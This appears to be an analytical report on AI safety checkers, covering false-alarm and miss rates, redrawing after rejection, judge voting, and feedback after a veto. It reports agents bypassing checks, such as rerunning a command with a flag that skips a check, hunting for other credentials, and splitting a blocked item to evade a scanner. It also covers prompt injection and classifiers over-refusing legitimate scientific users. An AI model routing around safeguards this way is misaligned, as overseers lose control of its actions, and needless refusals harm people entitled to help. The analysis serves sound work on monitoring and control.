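On these figures, the final system refused about a third fewer queries than the older design, not 87 percent fewer. It also refused more than either intermediate system. Moving from two classifiers to a probe cut the compute used for checking to an eighth but raised refusals from 36 to 50 per 100,000 queries. That is probably a good tradeoff for most products, but the 87 percent figure obscures the rise in refusals.

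The average increase in refusals can also be low even if people who ask about a restricted subject for good reasons are refused often. Suppose 1 percent of the 5,000 conversations concerned chemistry. If all 19 additional refusals fell on those 50 conversations, the classifiers would have refused 38 percent of them, while the overall increase stayed at 0.38 percentage points. The real share of chemistry conversations is unknown, but Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more noticeably on chemistry-related queries than on general traffic.

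Calibrating checkers to refuse equally often on general conversations can hide the same problem. In the later study, the researchers set the probe and the separate classifiers to refuse the same share of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but the probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

The choice of which average to limit matters. When setting their thresholds, Sharma and colleagues allowed false alarms to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations but accepted a false-alarm rate of up to 5 percent on single questions. An operator should therefore report false alarms separately for the groups most likely to trigger them, such as chemists, security engineers and nurses, and set a limit for each group. These groups are small, so a random sample of traffic will contain too few of their requests, and the operator will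 have to collect more.

### False alarms over a long run

An agent may face the checker hundreds of times during one task, which gives a rare error many chances to occur. If good actions trigger false alarms independently, the chance of at least one in *n* checked actions is:

1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ

Auto mode's published false-alarm rate is 0.4 percent. At that rate, a run of 200 checked actions has a 55 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The next table compares this rate with two others. One is 0.8 percent, which may be closer to the rate among the calls that reach the classifier. The other is 8.5 percent, the rate for auto mode's first stage alone.

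| Checked actions in the run | *α* = 0.4% | *α* = 0.8% | *α* = 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 15% | 83% |
| 50 | 18% | 33% | 99% |
| 200 | 55% | 80% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If every false alarm ended the run, a rate of 0.4 percent would be far too high for long tasks. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5 percent over 200 actions, the developer would need a rate of about 0.026 percent, roughly a sixteenth of auto mode's. Anthropic avoids this requirement by letting the agent continue. The agent learns why the classifier blocked the action, looks for a safer approach and, according to Anthropic, usually finds one. Each false alarm then leads to one retry, so a run of 200 actions needs 0.8 retries on average.

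This estimate assumes that a retry has the usual 99.6 percent chance of acceptance, but whatever caused the mistaken rejection is often still there. A task may require an action that looks dangerous, or the user's permission may be somewhere the checker can't read. The agent then proposes a slightly different version of the action, and the checker rejects it for the same reason. The same thing happens when Fable 5's classifiers check requests. Bricken and colleagues warn that resubmitting a refused request only produces another refusal, because the flagged content is still in the conversation.

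Auto mode stops the agent after three blocks in a row, and assuming that false alarms are independent can greatly understate how often they cause this. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, independence would mean that only about one in 80,000 runs of 200 actions contained three consecutive false alarms. If the average rate were the same but half of all false alarms were immediately followed by another, nearly one in ten runs would contain three in a row. The share of runs with any false alarm would fall from 55 to about 33 percent, because the errors would be concentrated in fewer runs.

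False alarms can also concentrate in particular kinds of task. An average of 0.4 percent could mean that the checker rejects no good actions on 49 tasks out of 50 and a fifth of them on the other one. This is plausible, since Ji and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 19.8 percent on their ambiguous maintenance requests. Auto mode may be useless to someone with that one task, and they couldn't tell from the published average.

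### A customer's count of denials

The one published figure from customers doesn't show how often false alarms interrupt real work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's product blog, reports on Gusto, a technology company whose engineers use auto mode. Gusto's team found in its own analysis that about 10 percent of its session transcripts since mid-May contained at least one denial. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks.

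The figure is equally consistent with the classifier having stopped nothing harmful at Gusto. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, 10 percent of sessions would contain a denial if each session had about 26 checked actions, all of them good. If the false-alarm rate there was close to zero, nearly all the denials were correct. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to read a sample of the denials and judge whether the user had authorised each action. The figure also counts a session with one denial the same as a session with fifteen.

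One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the classifier's rare interventions in his work made sense to him. This is mild evidence that many denials are correct, but it comes from one satisfied user in an article written to promote the product.

### Approval fatigue and switching the check off

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's manual permission prompts, up from the 93 percent it reported in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, since a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 percent if 97 percent of the actions were fine. The study of paid testers is better evidence of declining attention, because they caught fewer planted commands the more prompts they had already answered.

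Users' settings also show that many will give up protection to avoid interruptions. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent of all active users allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. These users were avoiding manual prompts, so the figures don't measure how many would switch off a classifier that raised too many false alarms.

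People review more carefully when they make fewer, larger decisions. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of this gap must come from preference, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a better one. Still, the gap suggests that designers who want real human judgement should ask for it rarely, and at points where the answer changes the work.

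If users can switch a checker off, making it stricter can let more misaligned actions through. Auto mode misses 17 percent of overeager actions with both stages. The first stage alone would miss only 6.6 percent, but it would raise about 21 times as many false alarms. If more than about 11 percent of users turned off this stricter version, more overeager actions would get through than with both stages, assuming that everyone would leave the two-stage version on and that all users face the same risks. An operator can prevent this by removing the switch, as companies can through Claude Code's managed settings, but users who meet many false alarms may then move their work to another tool.

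### Compared with no check, manual approval or a later release

The burden of false alarms is hard to judge without comparing it with what the operator would do otherwise. The table covers a run of 200 actions, two of them misaligned, which is a 1 percent base rate assumed for the example. It uses auto mode's false-alarm rate from March and the catch rates from the August study of testers.

| | Interruptions over good actions | Misaligned actions that take effect |
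|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 2 |
| Manual approval, at the testers' catch rate | 198 | 1.7 |
| Auto mode | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Under these assumptions, manual approval is the worst choice. If each prompt takes five seconds, the user spends over 16 minutes approving good actions and prevents about a quarter of one misaligned action. Auto mode prevents nearly two, with one retry in most runs. The comparison somewhat overstates auto mode's advantage, because the study's planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually reads every command.

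Some users already divide their work this way, saving their attention for the few actions where a mistake would be serious or would affect someone else. An engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews each comment before Claude Code posts it on a colleague's work.

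Running without a check makes sense only where misaligned actions are rare or easy to undo. Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, but this doesn't show that the check never slows teams down. Teams choose whether to adopt auto mode, and the more active ones may have adopted it first. The gain also seems to come from removing manual prompts, and running without any check would remove them too.

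For a developer with a powerful new model, the alternative to using an imprecise classifier may be a later release. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, and the new classifier arrived just over eight weeks after launch. During a delay that long, biologists would have used a weaker model for all their work. With the broad classifier, they used a weaker model only for biology and had Fable 5 for everything else, at least while it was available. Everyone else got Fable 5 sooner. Even with a very high false-alarm rate, the broad classifier left almost nobody worse off than a delay would have.

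This argument holds only if the system falls back to the model people would otherwise have used and notifies them, so that they can decide whether the weaker answer is good enough. The hidden safeguard on frontier-model development didn't notify them. The argument also weakens the longer a block lasts. A broad block that lasts eight weeks substitutes for a delay, but professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for their research after the August update. For them, the block should be compared with a classifier that can tell their work from an attacker's.

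For this group, Anthropic has a verification programme that gives approved life-science organisations access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. Verification lowers the base rate among these users, which justifies a higher threshold for them under the threshold rule. The remaining false alarms then affect people with legitimate questions but no organisation to vouch for them, such as independent researchers.

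## Drawing again after a rejection

When a false alarm leaves the user without an answer, the simplest remedy is to sample the same generator again on the same prompt. A redraw often gives the user a good answer, but it can also produce a misaligned output that the checker accepts. On some prompts, an accepted misaligned output is more likely than a good answer.

### The chance of a misaligned release

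Suppose the draws on one prompt are independent, with the same *m*, *α* and *β* each time. On each draw, the checker releases a misaligned output with probability *mβ*, releases a good one with probability (1 − *m*)(1 − *α*), and rejects the output with probability 1 − *s*. To release a misaligned output on the third draw, it has to reject two outputs and then accept a misaligned one, which has probability (1 − *s*)²*mβ*. Adding up these chances for *K* draws, counting the original one, gives a geometric series with the sum:

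chance of a misaligned release within *K* draws = *mβ*(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ) / *s*

As *K* grows, this chance rises towards *mβ*/*s*, the misaligned share of released outputs from the one-pass formulas. The two match because a loop with no limit eventually releases something, after an average of 1/*s* draws.

Drawing again after a rejection never lowers the checker's miss rate. The checker is no better at recognising the tenth misaligned output than the first, so each extra draw adds to the chance that one reaches the user. The only benefit of redrawing is that the user is less likely to end up with no output.

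The next table applies auto mode's error rates from March 2026 (*α* = 0.4 percent and *β* = 17 percent) to a hard prompt where 90 percent of the generator's outputs are misaligned.

| Draws allowed | Misaligned output released | Good output released | Nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3% | 10.0% | 74.7% |
| 3 | 35.3% | 23.0% | 41.8% |
| 10 | 57.3% | 37.3% | 5.4% |
| No limit | 60.6% | 39.4% | 0% |

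A system that stops at the first rejection releases a misaligned output 15.3 percent of the time. That figure more than doubles with three draws and reaches 60.6 percent with no limit on draws, even though the checker catches 83 percent of misaligned outputs. About 61 percent of released outputs are misaligned whatever the limit, so the limit affects only how often the system releases anything.

### Hard prompts behind an average

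Suppose 1 percent of prompts are hard in this way, and the generator goes wrong only 0.1 percent of the time on the rest. The average base rate is then about 1 percent. With one draw per prompt, the system releases a misaligned output on 0.17 percent of prompts. With unlimited redraws, it does so on 0.62 percent, and 97 percent of those releases come from the hard prompts. An operator who put the average base rate into the formula would expect 0.17 percent in both cases.

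Most of the benefit of redrawing comes on easy prompts, and nearly all of the harm comes on hard ones. On the easy prompts, unlimited redraws deliver a good output to another 0.48 percent of all users and add almost no misaligned releases. On the hard prompts, they deliver a good output to another 0.29 percent of all users and a misaligned one to another 0.45 percent.

Problems within a real task can vary widely in difficulty, as Iyengar shows in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026). Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27 percent of the time on average. Its measured success rates on individual problems imply that ten attempts would include a correct answer for only 61 percent of problems, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128. If every problem were equally hard, the figure would be 96 percent.

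An attacker can also turn an easy prompt into a hard one by planting instructions in it. In tests by Ning and colleagues, planted instructions succeeded against undefended agents in 32 to 60 percent of cases. Redrawing leaves the planted text in place, so the agent is about as likely to follow it again.

### The ceiling in programming tests

Stroebl and colleagues stated the resampling ceiling in 2024 and measured it on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. Their checker was the benchmark's own unit tests. To find out which accepted programs were correct, they ran those programs against HumanEval+, which adds many hidden tests. One task was to keep only the positive numbers in a list. An accepted program also converted decimals to integers, but the original tests didn't reveal this bug because they contained only integers.

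Wrong programs from several weaker models passed the tests so often that the models' accepted programs were less accurate than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. No number of redraws could bring those models up to GPT-4o's accuracy. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the maximum accuracy these models could reach by redrawing.

Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of passing programs that are wrong, *mβ*/*s*, is larger for weaker models. Iyengar reports that stronger models have a higher false-positive rate on the same benchmark, and presents this as a replication. But Iyengar's false-positive rate is a different quantity, *β*, the share of wrong programs that pass. It rises from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o.

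Both findings can be true, because strong models make fewer mistakes but their mistakes are harder to detect. With invented error rates of 90 percent for Vicuna-7B and 10 percent for GPT-4o, 12 percent of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3 percent of GPT-4o's. An operator who upgrades the generator may therefore release fewer misaligned outputs even though the checker catches a smaller share of those generated.

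Resetting the threshold can remove much of this effect for checkers that give scores. Iyengar compared wrong answers from two sizes of Llama 3.1 on 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90 percent of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is about what chance would produce. This correction doesn't work for test suites that only pass or fail a program, because they have no threshold to reset.

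### Paying for a stricter threshold with extra draws

Redrawing also reduces the harm from false alarms, so the operator can use a stricter checker. The next table allows unlimited draws. Its top two rows use auto mode's published error rates, and the third uses an invented setting that rejects half of all good outputs.

| Checker | *α* | *β* | Average draws at *m* = 1% | Misaligned releases at *m* = 1% | Misaligned releases at *m* = 90% |
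|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 1.01 | 0.17% | 60.6% |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.10 | 0.07% | 39.4% |
| Stricter setting | 50% | 2% | 2.02 | 0.04% | 26.5% |

A checker that rejects half of all good outputs would be useless for most products without redraws. When rejected outputs are redrawn and the base rate is 1 percent, the checker needs about two draws per prompt and cuts misaligned releases from 0.17 to 0.04 percent. Auto mode's first stage alone would achieve most of this reduction with about 10 percent more draws, if its miss rate were no higher on new cases.

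Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analysed this trade mathematically. They studied rejection sampling, which redraws until an answer's score passes a threshold, and proved results for a single question with independent draws. Their ROC curve plots the share of correct answers accepted, 1 − *α*, against the share of wrong answers accepted, *β*. The accuracy of the released answer depends on the generator's base rate and on the ratio between these two shares:

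share of released answers that are correct = (1 − *m*)(1 − *α*) / ((1 − *m*)(1 − *α*) + *mβ*)

The ratio (1 − *α*)/*β* is the slope of a straight line from the plot's origin to the checker's current setting. If the curve is concave, meaning that it gets steadily flatter away from the origin, a stricter setting makes this line steeper or leaves it unchanged, and so never reduces accuracy. If the curve bends the other way somewhere, a stricter setting can reduce accuracy.

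The proof also shows that there is a limit to how much a stricter threshold can help. As the threshold tightens, the ratio approaches the slope of the curve at the origin, which is how much more common the very highest scores are among correct answers than among wrong ones. If this slope is 25, the share of released answers that are wrong can't fall below 0.04 percent at a base rate of 1 percent, or below 26.5 percent on a hard prompt, regardless of the number of draws. But a checker that scores some correct answers higher than any wrong answer can reach perfect accuracy with a finite number of draws.

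Dorner and colleagues also proved that a checker's performance at a lenient threshold doesn't predict its performance at a strict one. The lenient end of the ROC curve determines the early gains, and the strict end determines the limit. Two checkers can look identical when the loop uses two draws on average, but with more draws one may stop improving while the other approaches perfection. An operator who plans to run a checker at a strict threshold has to measure its misses at that threshold.

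To test the theory, Dorner and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of a small set of mathematics questions and had open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families score them. The ROC curves closely predicted the accuracy of rejection sampling. On two full test sets, with at most 25 draws per question, the main patterns also held on average, although the theorems don't guarantee this. On one of these sets, two checkers of different sizes did equally well with few draws, but one did better than the other with more.

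They compared rejection sampling with best-of-*N*, which draws a fixed number of answers and releases the highest-scoring one. When the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate for the same average number of draws, and the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit as the number of draws grows. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, a concurrent theoretical paper from 2025, adds that the shortfall from the best possible result depends on the generator's coverage of good answers as well as on the ROC curve.

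The theorem compares thresholds for a loop that keeps drawing until it accepts an output, so it doesn't imply that a strict checker with unlimited draws is safer than a lenient one with a single draw. In the earlier mixture, where 1 percent of prompts are hard, the strict setting with unlimited draws releases a misaligned output on 0.27 percent of prompts, compared with 0.17 percent for both stages of auto mode and no redraws. Limiting the strict setting to seven draws reduces its figure to 0.11 percent, and 98.5 percent of prompts then get a good output, compared with 98.6 percent for one draw with auto mode. The limited strict setting therefore releases about a third fewer misaligned outputs than auto mode but uses twice as many draws.

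Iyengar found a similar relationship on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. With one attempt and no checker, an agent fixed 32.5 percent of the issues. Withholding attempts that a language-model checker scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1 percent, because the checker rejected some correct repairs and the agent could not try again. The best plan used no checker with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. However, Iyengar counts a wrong repair and a withheld one as equally bad. An operator who considers wrong releases worse should use a strict threshold even when fewer attempts are available, perhaps even with only one.

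These calculations all assume that the checker's false alarms vary from draw to draw. On some prompts, good answers always look dangerous, and the checker may reject all of them. If it does, *α* is 100 percent on that prompt and only misaligned outputs can pass, so with unlimited draws every released output is misaligned. Stroebl and colleagues raise the possibility that a checker rejects every correct solution to a task, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. Anthropic's experience suggests that it might, because refused requests trigger the same classifier again when resubmitted.

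### Pairing the generator with a different checker

Developers can also use the resampling ceiling to compare checkers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as the accuracy of accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy without a checker. This is the most that redrawing can add, and a developer can estimate it from one round of checking. Across 144 pairs of models, verifier gain tracked the actual improvement, more closely with up to ten attempts per problem than with three.

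The full study covered 37 open models and nine benchmarks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a checker in the same family, and most from a checker in a different family. Stronger models were generally more accurate checkers, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family.

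Similarity between the generator and the checker seems to explain part of this. Lu and colleagues converted the models' solutions into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how close each pair of models was. The closer the pair, the more of the generator's wrong answers the checker accepted. Another reason may be that some recent models already check their work while answering, so a second check by the same model adds little. The researchers found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of answers from Qwen3 models and 73 percent from DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2 percent from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

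Auto mode pairs one Claude model with another, so this result gives some reason for concern. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the actions, and according to Anthropic's March 2026 account, the same model judged them. Nobody has published a comparison with a classifier from another company. Auto mode does hide the agent's prose from the classifier, which removes some of the material that might resemble the classifier's own output.

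Checking helped more in mathematics and logic than on questions of factual knowledge. A model can confirm a completed Sudoku far more easily than it can solve one, but confirming an obscure fact requires knowing it. By this reasoning, a checker should be good at judging whether a visible command breaks a rule, but bad at judging whether a particular job belongs to the user if nothing it can read shows who owns the job.

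Verifier gain can mislead someone designing a veto. On the hard prompt, the checker raises the share of good outputs from 10 percent to 39 percent of releases. That 29-point gain would look excellent on a benchmark, yet most of what the system releases is misaligned. Lu and colleagues also kept the tenth attempt when the checker had rejected all ten. A vetoing system that did this would release an output its checker had just rejected.

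### Asking more judges

An operator can also use the extra computation to check each output with several judges. If the judges' errors were independent and each judge were right more often than not, a majority vote among enough of them would almost never be wrong. Iyengar tested this on published verdicts from eight language models that had judged answers by Llama 3.1 70B. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

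More votes make this problem worse. A randomly chosen judge accepts such an answer at least 75 percent of the time, and a majority of nine random calls accepts it at least 95 percent of the time. Voting makes the verdict that most judges would give more likely, so it corrects occasional mistakes but reinforces shared ones.

Iyengar derives the exact condition for harm. Let *α*₁ and *β*₁ be the error rates of one call, and *α*ₖ and *β*ₖ those of a majority of *k* calls. On a single prompt, the vote lowers the highest accuracy that redrawing can reach if:

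*β*ₖ / *β*₁ > (1 − *α*ₖ) / (1 − *α*₁)

Voting does harm if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. The table shows the effect of moving from one call to a majority of nine on MATH-500 and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | up by a factor of 1.05 | down by a quarter |
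| Correct answers accepted | up by a factor of 1.03 | up by a factor of 1.07 |
| Tasks on which the ceiling moved | down on 61% | up on 86% |
| Average ceiling | about 72% before and after | from 57% to 64% |

On MATH-500, the extra calls changed the share of problems with a correct final answer by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, they raised it by 1.2 points with four candidate answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64. A developer can't tell in advance whether extra calls will help, so they have to collect several verdicts on a labelled sample and measure how often the judges are wrong together.

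*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) had models pick the best of 128 of their own answers. Spending more computation on the evaluation made the rankings more stable, but wrong answers kept outscoring right ones. On average, the selected answers still fell 14.3 percentage points short of what a perfect selector would have achieved.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports more optimistic results, finding that verifiers improve with repeated evaluation, finer-grained scores and separate criteria, including on long runs by agents that use tools. The disagreement may partly depend on which of these changes produces the improvement. Repetition can only average out noise, whereas splitting a judgement into separate questions changes what the judge considers and could expose an error that every judge had been making.

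For a veto, the operator can instead reject an output if any judge rejects it. This causes more false alarms, which the operator can handle by drawing again. A misaligned output still gets through if every judge accepts it.

### From correctness to alignment

These experiments all measure whether an answer is correct in programming, mathematics, science or a similar subject, not whether an action stays within what a user authorised. The *K*-draw formula applies unchanged to authorisation, because it needs only the three rates and independent draws. The theorem about concave ROC curves also applies, with "good" in place of "correct".

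Prompts probably differ enormously in difficulty here too, perhaps even more than in mathematics, because misalignment is rare on ordinary requests and common under an attack or an ambiguous instruction. Judges are also likely to share errors. Anthropic found that when its classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually read consent into something the user had said, and another model reading the same words may well make the same mistake.

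The benchmark numbers don't carry over to alignment. It is normal for a model to get a benchmark problem wrong half the time, but a generator that overstepped its instructions half the time on ordinary requests would not be fit for release. The advantage of a checker from another model family is also less certain for alignment. Models from different families may share training data that leads them to interpret what a vague request permits in similar ways, or a checker may lack the evidence it needs, in which case its family makes no difference.

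An agent's attempts are less independent than separate answers to a mathematics problem, because the agent usually has a record of the rejection and its earlier accepted actions may have changed the environment. A generator that runs with little randomness can propose almost the same action each time, so redrawing mostly adds delay.

### When to stop

Let a misaligned release be *H* times as harmful as a good release is useful, where the alternative to both is to stop and release nothing. Leaving out the cost of computation, another draw is worth its risk if:

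*H* < (1 − *m*)(1 − *α*) / (*mβ*)

With auto mode's error rates, the right-hand side is about 5,850 at a base rate of 0.1 percent and 0.65 on the hard prompt. Drawing again on the hard prompt therefore makes sense only if the harm from releasing a misaligned output is smaller than the benefit of a good one.

The rule doesn't depend on how many draws the system has made, so an operator who knew a prompt's base rate exactly would either redraw until something passed or never redraw. A limit on the number of draws is useful because the operator doesn't know the base rate, and each rejection is evidence that the prompt is hard. The next table shows the calculation for the mixture in which 1 percent of prompts are hard.

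| Rejections so far | Chance that the prompt is hard | Next draw releases a good output | Next draw releases a misaligned output | Draw again if *H* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98.6% | 0.17% | 580 |
| 1 | 61% | 45% | 9.3% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 99.6% | 10% | 15% | 0.7 |

After one rejection, the prompt is more likely to be hard than easy, and after two it is almost certainly hard. The limit on *H* falls with each rejection, so if the next draw isn't worth its risk, no later one will be either. In this mixture, one redraw is reasonable when the possible errors are minor, but a second almost never is. If an error could be as harmful as an irreversible deletion, the system should stop at the first rejection or not rely on the checker at all.

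Stroebl and colleagues found low limits on the number of useful attempts in their experiments for the same reason. They gave each correct program a reward of 1, subtracted a penalty of 0 to 8 for each wrong program that passed the tests, and treated computation as free. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts because models solved the easy tasks quickly, leaving the hard ones for later attempts. This share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and slowly for Code Llama, and the researchers couldn't identify why.

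If the checker always rejects a certain kind of good action, several rejections in a row may mean that the task looks dangerous, not that the generator is misbehaving. Another draw is then likely to be rejected too. A run of rejections is therefore a reason to stop redrawing and try something else, whether or not the generator is at fault.

After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user, if there is one. Under the assumptions above, three draws would be too many if each retry were a plain redraw, because the third would be more likely to release a misaligned output than a good one. However, auto mode returns the reason for each denial with an instruction to look for a safer path, so the next attempt should be better than a redraw. Whether three is a sensible limit depends on how much better, and Anthropic hasn't published that figure.

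Some misaligned actions also get through before the limits take effect. Suppose an agent keeps attempting misaligned actions, and the classifier misses each one independently 17 percent of the time. The chance that at least one gets through before three denials in a row is 1 − 0.83³, or 43 percent. At the 70 percent miss rate that Ji and colleagues measured for actions that reached the classifier, the chance is 97 percent.

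The session limit of twenty denials covers an agent that mixes blocked actions with permitted ones and so never gets three denials in a row. An ordinary session should rarely reach the limit by accident, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent it would take about 5,000 good actions to produce twenty denials, unless false alarms cluster in certain tasks. But by the time the classifier has blocked twenty misaligned actions, it will have missed about four others on average, so the limit acts late where a single miss could be serious.

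A system that stops redrawing can also fall back to another model or escalate to a person. The next table compares these options after a first rejection on the hard prompt. The fallback models' base rates and the careful reviewer's 90 percent are invented. The 13.6 percent is the share of dangerous commands that the paid testers refused in Anthropic's August study. Both reviewers approve every good action, and each fallback model gets one draw through the same checker.

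| Response to the first rejection | Misaligned output released | Good output released | Nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 15.3% | 10.0% | 74.7% |
| Redraw, up to three draws in all | 35.3% | 23.0% | 41.8% |
| Fall back to a model that is misaligned 20% of the time on this prompt | 17.8% | 69.5% | 12.7% |
| Fall back to a model that is misaligned 90% of the time on this prompt | 26.7% | 17.4% | 55.9% |
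| Escalate to a reviewer who refuses 90% of misaligned actions | 22.8% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Escalate to a reviewer who refuses 13.6% of misaligned actions | 79.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% |

Falling back to another model works very well if the prompt isn't also hard for that model. If it is, falling back is no better than a redraw. Iyengar's results suggest that shared difficulty is common, at least in mathematics. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of the 128 problems, each model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. Mixing the two added 1.6 percentage points of accuracy, compared with the roughly 5 points it would have added if their failures had been independent. An operator should therefore choose a fallback model by testing it on prompts where the main model's outputs were rejected, not by its average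 performance.

Escalation depends even more on who receives the request. Handing a rejected action to someone who approves almost everything is far worse than any number of redraws, because it releases most of what the checker caught. The testers' refusal rate may be too pessimistic, because they were answering routine prompts, while a person consulted only after several denials has been interrupted less often and knows that something looked wrong. But when auto mode reaches its limits, it returns to manual approvals, which can bring a long series of prompts, and the testers refused only about 5 percent of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. A designer can reduce this risk by showing the person why the checker objected and asking which target or action they meant to authorise, instead of only asking them to approve the rejected command.

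## Regenerating with feedback or tighter constraints

Regenerating without changing anything repeats the risk that led to the rejection. To reduce that risk, a system can give the generator the reason for the veto, tighten its instructions, restrict the tokens or actions available to it, or switch to another model, as Fable 5's fallback does. Any of these changes can lower the base rate, *m*, but can also raise the miss rate, *β*, because the checker then reviews a different mix of outputs.

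| Change before the next attempt | Base rate | Miss rate | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the reason for the veto | Falls if the generator can fix the fault | May rise, because the generator writes the next output to meet the objection | The system finishes more tasks |
| Tighten the instructions | Falls, sometimes steeply | Little evidence either way | Little loss if the instructions are right |
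| Restrict tokens or actions | The forbidden kind of error disappears, but others may become more common | Rises if the checker already caught the forbidden kind | Falls if a good output needs something forbidden |
| Switch to another model | Depends on whether the prompt is also hard for that model | Unknown until someone measures it for that model | Usually a weaker answer |

Feedback works better when it is specific. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025), a study of repeated prompting, found that vague feedback often stopped helping or lowered quality after a few turns, while targeted feedback reliably changed what it was meant to change. "This was blocked, try again" may therefore be little better than regenerating without feedback, whereas "the user did not ask you to delete remote branches" identifies what to fix.

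### Deny-and-continue

When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, Claude Code returns the denial to the agent in place of the command's result. The denial includes the reason and an instruction to treat the boundary in good faith by looking for a safer path and not routing around the block. Anthropic calls this deny-and-continue, and because of it, a false alarm usually results in only one retry.

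Two incidents in Anthropic's log show why the instruction is needed. In one, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with a flag that skipped the check. In the other, the agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Both times, the agent treated a refusal as a technical obstacle, and it could treat a veto the same way. OpenAI's internal model did this when it split a blocked item into pieces that the scanner didn't recognise.

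Telling the agent why its output was rejected probably helps most when the agent was overeager or made an honest mistake, because it then learns where the boundary is. It should help less after a prompt injection, since the planted text is still in the agent's context. A model pursuing its own goal could use the explanation to learn what the classifier catches.

Anthropic's account gives overall error rates for auto mode but no separate miss rate for retries. The case for deny-and-continue needs that rate, because an action that passes after a denial may be a safer alternative or the same misaligned action in a form that the classifier doesn't recognise. The 17 percent miss rate doesn't show how often each happens.

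### Comparing feedback with a plain redraw

For the earlier hard prompt, *m* was 90 percent and *β* was 17 percent. Suppose feedback lowers *m* to 50 percent but raises *β* to 40 percent, while the false-alarm rate stays at 0.4 percent.

| Response to the first rejection | Misaligned output released | Good output released | Nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 15.3% | 10.0% | 74.7% |
| Redraw once | 26.7% | 17.4% | 55.9% |
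| Regenerate once with feedback | 30.2% | 47.2% | 22.6% |

Feedback makes the generator much better, yet the system releases more misaligned outputs than it would after a plain redraw. To see why, write *m*′ and *β*′ for the rates after the change. The second attempt happens only if the checker rejects the first, which has probability 1 − *s* in both cases. The second attempt then releases a misaligned output with probability *mβ* after a redraw and *m*′*β*′ after feedback. Regeneration therefore releases fewer misaligned outputs than a redraw only if:

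*m*′*β*′ < *mβ*

In the example, *mβ* is 15.3 percent and *m*′*β*′ is 20 percent, so feedback fails the test. Feedback cut the base rate by a factor of 1.8, so the miss rate could have risen by the same factor, to 30.6 percent, before feedback did any harm.

Feedback that fails this test can still be better than a plain redraw, because the operator also cares about good outputs. Let a misaligned release again be *H* times as harmful as a good one is useful. A second attempt with feedback is worth its risk if *H* is below about 2.5 (49.8/20), and a plain redraw only if *H* is below 0.65. With these figures, it is best to regenerate with feedback when *H* is below 2.5 and to stop when it is higher, so a plain redraw is never best. The *mβ* test matters most to an operator who has set a limit on misaligned releases regardless of the benefit.

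The test also covers only the next attempt. If both loops allow three attempts and the assumed rates still hold on the third, the loop with feedback releases a misaligned output 34.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.3 percent for plain redraws. These rates are nearly equal because the checker accepts a second attempt more often after feedback, so fewer runs reach a third. The loop with feedback also releases a good output 58 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for plain redraws.

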